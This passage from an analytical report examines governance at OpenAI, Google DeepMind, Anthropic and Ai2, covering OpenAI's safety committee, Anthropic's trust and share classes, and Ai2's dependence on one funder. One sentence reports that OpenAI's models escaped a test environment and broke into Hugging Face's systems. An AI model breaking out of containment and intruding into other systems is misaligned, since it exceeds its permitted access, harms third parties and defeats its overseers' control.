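Both readings are plausible. Clause 8 refers broadly to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and could easily include the means to do safety research. But the part of the committee's mandate quoted in clause 9 is about "processes and practices" in developing and releasing models. That phrase probably covers the processors used by a team building monitoring software for OpenAI's next model, but it might not cover those used by a team studying systems nobody will build for five years.

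The two documents that might settle the matter are not public: a resolution of the non-profit's board from September 15, 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta but did not have to publish it, and by September 2026 it had not explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. If the committee had never reviewed a computing budget, the company could argue that the committee has no right to start.

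The committee might use clause 11 to get the team's processors back indirectly, by withholding the next model until the company returns them. It would have to present the team's work as a precaution against a risk from that model. The Foundation could also try clause 13, which requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But the clause mentions research, models, tools and employees, not computing power, and most of the directors who would make the demand also sit on the company's board.

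This assumes that the committee hears about the cut. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, so if executives moved the processors without telling the board, he would not know either. The attorney general would have no right to advance notice, because clause 19 does not list budget cuts.

### The first year under the new structure

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that other releases had slipped because it wanted more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted.

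A delay costs a company revenue, so the delays are weak evidence against the prediction that money determines decisions. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had disclosed which models were delayed, for how long, and what worried the committee. The committee has had this power since 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the restructuring.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI assigned the Safety and Security Committee to oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the models. The campaigners marked the company as "potentially noncompliant" with clause 8, arguing that such incidents call its priorities into question. That judgment seems hasty, because a company can handle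 a danger badly without putting shareholders first.

OpenAI slowed its training in August, when a preliminary assessment suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, but in September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for standards that bind every laboratory. Neither account attributes these decisions to the committee. Executives appear to have made them, and could have done so in a company without a foundation.

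The Foundation and the company have almost the same board members. OpenAI defends this as a way to avoid fragmented governance and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The overlap does make the Foundation and the company less likely to work against each other. But the Foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, and most of the people who hold that power would be voting on themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers to appear on OpenAI's website.

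On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was joining its board. His appointment raised the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board to two out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreement, accepts that this met the minimum but calls the appointment a public relations move during an uproar over safety. But Christiano's expertise is relevant to the decisions the Foundation can block, and campaigners had asked for this kind of appointment.

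The appointment met Delaware's condition, which required two directors who were not on the company's board. California's wording is less clear because clause 14 refers to "at least one current" director of the non-profit. OpenAI originally described this as an existing director leaving the company's board. It recruited Christiano instead, which added an independent director without removing any of the others from the company's board. Bonta could object if he read "current" strictly, but even the Report Card treats the requirement as met.

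The two people who serve only the Foundation can't outvote the nine who also serve the company. They can record their objections, and one of them, Kolter, can run the committee.

The committee's lack of staff may matter more than its lack of votes. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was "not a research organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If so, the committee gets most of its information about the company's models from the company itself.

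### What the critics get right and wrong

Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in September. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. This verdict is milder than the campaigners' language elsewhere suggests. Outsiders can check little, because the contract, the company's conflict-of-interest policy and the meetings with the attorneys general are all private.

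The Report Card is harsher and in places less accurate. It takes the agreement to mean that OpenAI must put its mission ahead of profit in general, although the memorandum requires this only for safety and security. It also claims that the Foundation must properly staff its Safety and Security Committee. Clause 13 requires the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably asks for, so if the Foundation asks for little, it may receive little without anyone breaking the agreement.

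The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The word "safely" did disappear from the mission statement on the non-profit's tax form for 2024, as The Conversation reported. But clause 3 preserves the mission in the certificate of incorporation, which is the legally binding text, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not announced any change to its mission since the restructuring. The change to the tax form may still reveal something about OpenAI's priorities.

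Its complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which also does business with OpenAI. These ties make clause 15 look weak, because the board decides which of its own members are independent, though they don't show that OpenAI overpaid. A committee of the House of Representatives is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

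OpenAI's fullest response to the doubts about its oversight has been to let outside organisations assess its safeguards and monitoring on site. It began a pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot could give the public better information than the committee has provided, but it doesn't replace the committee's power to halt a release.

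The first annual report on the company's progress would answer several of these questions. The memorandum sets no date for it, but "at least annually" implies a deadline of late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, and none seems to have appeared since.

### A large fortune and small grants

OpenAI's non-profit was almost inactive for years after its staff moved to the company. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in non-profits, warned that such figures leave out much of the charity's purpose, because it was also supposed to make sure the company's products served humanity.

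The restructuring made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. On the day the restructuring closed, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and spread its benefits, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to give away at least $1 billion over the following year; at $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

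By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, so $1 billion is about 0.5% of it. If the 5% minimum for private foundations applied to the Foundation, it would have to spend about $10 billion a year. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, with a seventh of the wealth, spends about $1.05 billion a year.

The Foundation can partly excuse this because nearly all its wealth is in shares of one unlisted company, which are harder to sell than a normal endowment's investments. The Hughes institute was in a similar position until it sold its aircraft company in 1985. The Foundation also made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and a charity that spends billions before it has staff will probably waste some of the money.

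Critics also find the slow pace odd given OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman has said he expects the company to have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A foundation that believed this would have good reason to spend more of its resilience money before then.

The Foundation's programmes include life sciences, AI resilience and support for charities and communities. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, leads the life sciences programme. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who once ran its robotics team, leads AI resilience. In September 2026 the Foundation announced projects on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, public health data and voice technology.

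These are sensible causes, but they have little to do with what OpenAI's scientists study. The company was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of US press reports. The Foundation's planned grants are about 2% of that. It can influence the direction of AI research far more effectively through its seats and vetoes than through its grants.

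Resilience grants also give the Foundation a conflict of interest, because independent researchers might use them to find faults in OpenAI's models, which would cost the company money and reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation will favour projects that help the company, such as teaching people who might lose their jobs to use ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Foundation co-founded RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their part from company funds, so the Foundation may have covered an expense that OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid.

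### Why the court did not decide whether OpenAI broke its promise

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the arrangement. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused it, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He asked the court to order the return of more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove the two men from their posts and unwind the restructuring, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. He had earlier asked the judge to intervene because OpenAI lacked the attorneys general's approval, but she refused, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a filing before the trial.

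The time limits were three years for a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). That made the cut-off dates August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much sooner.

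After a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for about 90 minutes and agreed with OpenAI. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and said that substantial evidence supported it. Their finding is easy to understand because Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's first product were public knowledge by the summer of 2021, and Musk had taken part in the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company.

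The verdict form covered only timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the court left open whether a charity may move its staff and technology into a company with investors, and whether Musk's gifts came with any condition. OpenAI's lawyers said they did not. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified for OpenAI that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had created about $200 billion for the non-profit (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their testimony is a good answer to the claim that insiders emptied the charity, but a weaker one to the claim that it abandoned its purpose, since OpenAI's founders did not set it up to raise money.

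The result also shows how hard it is for a donor to choose the right moment to sue. In 2019 the non-profit still managed the company, the caps were in place and nobody could point to a loss. By the time the caps and much of that control were about to disappear, the deadline for suing over the original decision had passed. Attorneys general are in a better position, because what Musk knew in 2021 has no obvious bearing on a case they might bring, and Bonta expressly reserved his rights in the memorandum. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) reports that his office had confirmed by July 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI.

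Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI did appeal to that court in the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

### The approach of public shareholders

The verdict removed the largest legal obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares on the stock market. OpenAI filed confidentially with the SEC in June 2026. By early December it planned to list in 2027 but had set no date. It needed the money because it had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought from private investors.

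A listing would give OpenAI many more owners who care about the share price, while the foundation that controls it must put the mission first in safety decisions. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that monitors OpenAI, wants the SEC to make the company explain this risk to investors. She also points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board, because the Class N stock is separate. It could therefore sell shares to fund its grants without losing that right, though each sale would make it easier for the other shareholders to dismiss directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

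The prospect of those shareholders is already affecting how OpenAI works. On December 3, 2026, Brockman wrote to employees that a public company would face closer scrutiny of its business results, and that most projects should aim to deliver something within about six months. According to US press reports, management also asked staff to favour projects that would soon bring in revenue over those that would add users. In Aghion and colleagues' model, companies tighten control over researchers as a payoff comes closer, and Brockman's deadline also tightens control. The memorandum gives the Foundation no say in whether a project survives this change unless the project concerns safety or security, though the Foundation could replace the company's directors.

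## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: independent trustees in companies with shareholders

OpenAI started as a charity and later took investors. DeepMind and Anthropic had shareholders from the beginning, and their founders tried to give people with no financial stake authority over those shareholders. DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate this after selling the whole company to Google, and failed. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, wrote an early version of such an arrangement into the documents for its first large funding round. Its trust remained in place after the company listed on the stock market, though Anthropic's founders now have a say over the board seat that determines the majority.

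### DeepMind asks for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders obtained two unusual conditions, a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. According to a 2019 article in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, the two sides signed an agreement that gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. Google never published the board's membership. Because artificial general intelligence didn't exist yet, the agreement gave the board little to decide.

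DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get something stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said it would separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a form that British law does not recognise. Independent directors would have sat on its board. In April 2021 Hassabis told employees that the talks were over. Instead, a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would check DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

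Google had little reason to agree to a separation. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year's accounts show that Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A separate DeepMind would still have needed funding from Google, which would have been paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled. The founders had no shares left to bargain with. They could have threatened to leave with their best researchers, but when OpenAI's staff made that threat in 2023, they already had an offer of jobs from Microsoft.

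For several years the failure had little visible effect on what DeepMind researched. Its best-known projects were a program that plays the board game Go and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind began publishing AlphaFold's predictions in a free database in 2021, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

Google's priorities changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up work on the models it now calls Gemini. The condition about military use also seems to no longer hold. According to TIME, about 200 employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google DeepMind to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new policy.

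### What Google let its researchers publish

Before the merger, Google's managers were already intervening in publication in the company's own research division. In December 2020 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had added a review of papers on "sensitive topics" to its usual check for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as emotion recognition, the classification of people by race or gender, the oil industry or China.

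In at least three cases, Google managers asked authors not to show the company's technology in a bad light. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, like the one that picks videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said instead that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and it no longer credited the Google researchers.

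Google pointed out that it had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and three cases are few by comparison. But the rule applied before research began, so the three cases don't include any projects that researchers decided not to propose, and nobody can count those.

Timnit Gebru's departure that month is the best-known dispute. Gebru led Google's team on AI ethics with Margaret Mitchell. She and Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper discussed the risks of ever larger language models, including the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text from the web, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected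 and why, and said that if Google refused, she would agree a date to leave. Google ended her employment within days, and she later founded a research institute.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday but had never resigned. Colleagues said Google often approved papers at the last minute. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest.

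Both sides agree that a manager ordered the paper's withdrawal, which matters more here than whether she resigned. Dean's second objection was scientific, and a conference's own referees exist to judge such objections. The referees accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. A university can rarely order a professor to withdraw an accepted paper, but a company can make withdrawal a condition of the job. In February 2021, Google promised to revise its review process. It also fired Mitchell that month, saying that she had copied confidential files out of the company.

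Google DeepMind's later restrictions had a different purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review that required authors to convince several staff members. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer, the 2017 Google design on which almost all language models depend. The laboratory had reportedly blocked a paper that made Gemini look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on ChatGPT's weaknesses that might have looked like an attack on a rival. Google DeepMind replied that it publishes hundreds of papers a year, which is true, but it could still hold back the few that would help a competitor most.

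Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, had been known for its openness. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic could choose its own governance structure because its founders still controlled the company when they designed it. They argued that the legal pressures on directors all come from shareholders and so favour profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that legal form gives the public no way to hold directors to the company's stated purpose. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder".

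The trust was designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds special stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the original plan as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or on how much money Anthropic had raised, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

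Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year's search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, has chaired the trust since the start. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Two more founding trustees left in January 2026, when the trust appointed the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Anthropic, 2026).

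Trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data, or if the burden of meeting the request would clearly outweigh its value to the trust. The company must also give the trust advance notice of certain major decisions, but this notice does not give the trust power to veto them.

The trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries, and it relies on a Delaware statute for non-charitable trusts. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The state attorneys general who forced OpenAI to change its plans used their authority over charities, and they probably have no comparable authority over this trust. If the trustees neglected their mission, the company they are supposed to supervise and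 its investors would be the ones entitled to sue.

### The majority, and the seat that decides it

In 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now held a majority, with four of the seven seats. The trust's other three appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

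That majority had ended by early October. Kreps was no longer a director and his successor had not yet joined the board, according to a list in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed a confidential draft prospectus on June 1 and published a full version on October 26. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

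Under the new share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus, Class T stock still elects a majority of the board and has no economic rights. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock. These partners include Amazon and Google, which refused DeepMind an independent board but has accepted a stake in Anthropic without votes.

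Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. If the public and other investors have 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and it gains votes whenever Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If they cannot reach a majority, it generally follows the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus. Amodei therefore needs three other founders to be sure of winning.

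The prospectus says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes one exception, the seventh director, whom the trust nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

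| Who chooses | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 seats, one of them vacant | 3 seats |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | None | 1 seat |
| Other shareholders | 3 seats | 3 seats, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

If the trustees want to delay a model that Amodei wants to release, they cannot order the delay, and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, they cannot dismiss him. They can replace three directors with people who share their view, but those three need a fourth vote, and the seventh director took office with the founders' approval. OpenAI's outside directors also needed one more vote before they could fire Altman.

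The nominating committee's composition further strengthens the founders' position. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This allows a founder to help decide whom the trust may appoint.

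If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment and the founders' privilege ends. The trust can then keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a board slower to take over.

### Who can overrule the trust

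The oldest criticism of the trust concerns a clause, disclosed by Anthropic at the start, that lets large enough majorities of the stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had never demonstrated that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because the trust's power to resist investors depends on how large a majority they need to change it.

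Anthropic had explained its reasons for the override in advance. It regarded the trust as an experiment, thought that few people get such a design right the first time, and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The majority required for an override would also rise as the trust gained power. This reasoning has some merit, because trustees who appoint one another can go wrong too, and without an override nobody could remove them. But a rising threshold reassures outsiders only if they can see the numbers. In October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, and the version of the charter then in force contained no override, so loops concluded that the override must be in the agreement.

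A paper that Fortune (2026) discussed in June rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors can end Anthropic's trust. That power might reassure public shareholders. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent way to dissolve the foundation above them and would need the attorneys general to agree to new terms.

The listing has changed who can override the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain special matters. The number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. This gives more power to people with less to gain personally from a high share price, and is a better safeguard than giving every employee an equal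 vote.

It also gives Anthropic's staff and founders a formal way to win a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023. They could vote instead of threatening to resign, and the company would keep working in the meantime. Anthropic says that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but independent trustees were meant to keep the company from having to rely on its founders' stewardship.

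The founders also reported holding about 1.7 billion Class A shares among them, including some options. This stake was roughly 9% of the company and was worth about $165 billion at the end of the first day's trading. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, the founders would lose about $1.65 billion and the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but their personal loss would still be about $330 million.

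### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main documented activity is choosing directors. Two of the directors it chose, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which examines dangerous models. Neither made his career in AI safety. thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and these appointments support that view.

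The trust also gives advice. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for testing models and adding safeguards, required executives to tell the board and the trust of a decision to release a more dangerous model before going ahead. The board also had to consult the trust before changing the policy. Neither the release nor the policy change required the trust's consent. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised annual series, ends with a commentary by the trust.

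There is no public record of the trust asking to delay a release, as OpenAI's safety committee has done, or redirecting a research team. Anthropic's trustees may have influenced decisions in private, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day matters. It expected them to focus on questions about extreme events, such as whether the company takes catastrophic risks seriously enough before it releases a model. Years without a visible intervention could therefore mean that the trustees were satisfied or that they were weak.

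The strongest recent promise came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The prospectus warns investors that the company's purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities. But thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced research unilaterally, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it does. If the two positions conflicted, the trust could express its view by replacing directors, and the founders would have a say in the decisive replacement.

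### How the four predictions fare

DeepMind never changed its legal form, so its history is not a direct test of whether ownership matters, but it can be compared with OpenAI's. Under Google's ownership throughout, DeepMind published freely while its research was far from any product, and much less freely once Gemini had to compete with ChatGPT. OpenAI, under a non-profit board, stopped describing its models in the same period and gave competition as one reason. Two laboratories with different owners behaved alike under the same pressure, which counts against prediction 1. Gebru's case counts slightly in favour of the prediction, because the sensitive topics review protected the reputation of a company with products to sell.

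The prediction that money decides fits DeepMind well. Its rich parent company supported it patiently for a decade and could have withdrawn that support at any time. The prediction is harder to apply to Anthropic. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before its listing raised about another $79 billion, and Pfeffer and Salancik would expect reserves that large to give it considerable freedom. But it has also promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses it, which is almost four years' revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could afford to pause for some time, but it would have to keep paying for processors that brought in no revenue.

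Accountability at Google was strong in the sense that someone above the researchers could say no. But the executives answered to the company, and there is no public record of any decision by the ethics board, which was supposed to answer to everyone else. Anthropic's trustees more closely resemble the charity managers whom Brody described as having no principals, since they choose their own successors and have no shareholders of their own to satisfy. Anthropic's remedy is the override, which protects the company from bad trustees but also from good ones who become inconvenient.

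The evidence for staff control is mixed. Google's researchers could not save Gebru's job or stop the embargo on papers, even though their skills were scarce and other companies wanted to hire them. At Anthropic, founders who still run the company hold most of the ordinary votes, and employees also vote on the questions that matter most to the trust. Unlike the staff Glaeser had in mind, Anthropic's founders are also owners, and they kept control by writing it into the charter before they sold shares on the stock market.

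## The Allen Institute for AI: a laboratory that depends on one donor

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle with about 200 staff. Like OpenAI, it trains language models, but unlike OpenAI, it never moved that work into a company with investors. Nearly all its money came from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and, after he died in 2018, from his estate. A new foundation has since become its main funder and has reportedly begun to fund its work differently. Ai2's legal form and stated purpose have stayed the same, so its recent history is a good test of whether the funder or the legal form decides what a laboratory studies.

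### Allen's money and Allen's board

Allen founded Ai2 in 2014 for what Ai2 (2023) calls "high-impact AI research and engineering". The mission statement on its 2024 tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, adds that the work should serve the common good and help preserve the environment. Almost any AI project of public value would fit this mission, so the board can't use it to choose between a better language model and a better climate model. Whoever controls the budget makes that choice.

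For about a decade, Ai2 mostly controlled its own research agenda. Allen's company Vulcan, and later his estate, gave it core funding as an overall sum each year, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. At the end of 2024, none of Ai2's net assets were under donor restrictions.

The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* show how fast the sums grew:

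| Year | Donations received | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $53 million | $44 million |
| 2022 | $103 million | $97 million |
| 2023 | $110 million | $111 million |
| 2024 | $204 million | $145 million |

Donations made up at least 99% of Ai2's income in each of these years, although it had also produced start-ups, one of which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. From 2023 Ai2 filed its returns on the form for private foundations, as expected for a charity that depends on one donor.

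Ai2 had a surplus of $60 million in 2024, but the value of its land, buildings and equipment rose by almost exactly that amount during the year, so the surplus added little to its reserve. Excluding that property, it had net assets of about $18 million, enough to cover six weeks of spending. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, a laboratory with one main funder and such a small reserve had little independence.

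The board was close to the donor too. Its chair, Bill Hilf, ran Vulcan from 2016 to 2024, according to Future in Review, and chaired Ai2 for at least the last four of those years. Allen's sister Jody, who leads the estate, is listed as a director from 2024. Ai2's *Board of Directors* lists the others that year as the president of the University of Washington, a computer scientist from the same university, two investors and the head of Microsoft's research division.

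### Models that outsiders can take apart

In 2024 Ai2 had nine project teams, each with its own research goals, and they published 230 papers. Some teams worked on language or on giving AI systems common sense, one ran a search engine for scientific papers, and four worked on the environment.

Ai2's best-known product is OLMo, a family of language models that it began releasing in early 2024. Companies that describe a model as open usually publish only its weights, the numbers that training produces. Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and the tools it used for testing. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* also mentions intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

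Suppose a model correctly answers a difficult question from a medical exam. A researcher who has only the weights can't easily tell whether the model worked out the answer or the question was in its training data. With OLMo, the researcher can search that data and, if the question isn't there, test copies of the model saved during training to find out roughly when it began to answer correctly.

Companies seldom release this much, since rivals could copy their methods. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that if nobody did, fewer teams could contribute and a small number of companies would set the field's technical direction. Ai2 has an interest in making this argument, because it raises money on the strength of its openness. But Nathan Lambert, a researcher who left in 2026, concedes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that its models were "far from the frontier in performance", even for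 their size. He thinks their value lies in letting other people study how training works. At one leading university, he heard many graduate students say they were building on OLMo.

Lambert also describes how one large project began in the summer of 2024, when he started gathering colleagues to work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. They wanted to post-train the base version of Meta's Llama 3 better than Meta had, and they released the result, Tülu 3, that autumn. Their paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method in which a program checks a model's answers, for instance to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones. Ai2 could move this quickly because its core funding let it reassign people and processors without a funder's approval.

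### A new foundation takes over

The Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation set up on instructions Allen left, launched publicly in August 2025 with $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's main backer. At launch, it said it would spend at least $500 million over four years on bioscience, the environment and AI. It wants AI to speed up solutions that "improve the health of our planet and its people". A general language model that other researchers can examine in detail serves that goal only indirectly, unlike a tool for finding cancer treatments.

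The fund's opening budget was also too small to cover Ai2's 2024 spending, even if the fund had supported nobody else. It announced $500 million over four years, an average of $125 million a year, and Ai2 had spent $145 million. The fund called the $500 million a minimum and expects to receive much of the proceeds from Allen's sports teams, one of which, the Portland Trail Blazers, is being sold for a reported $4.25 billion.

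In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing people who knew the situation, that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with a process based on proposals. The sources expected the fund to favour practical applications over open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. The account is credible even though its sources are anonymous, because the reply doesn't contradict the report about proposals and the expected preference for applications matches the fund's published priorities.

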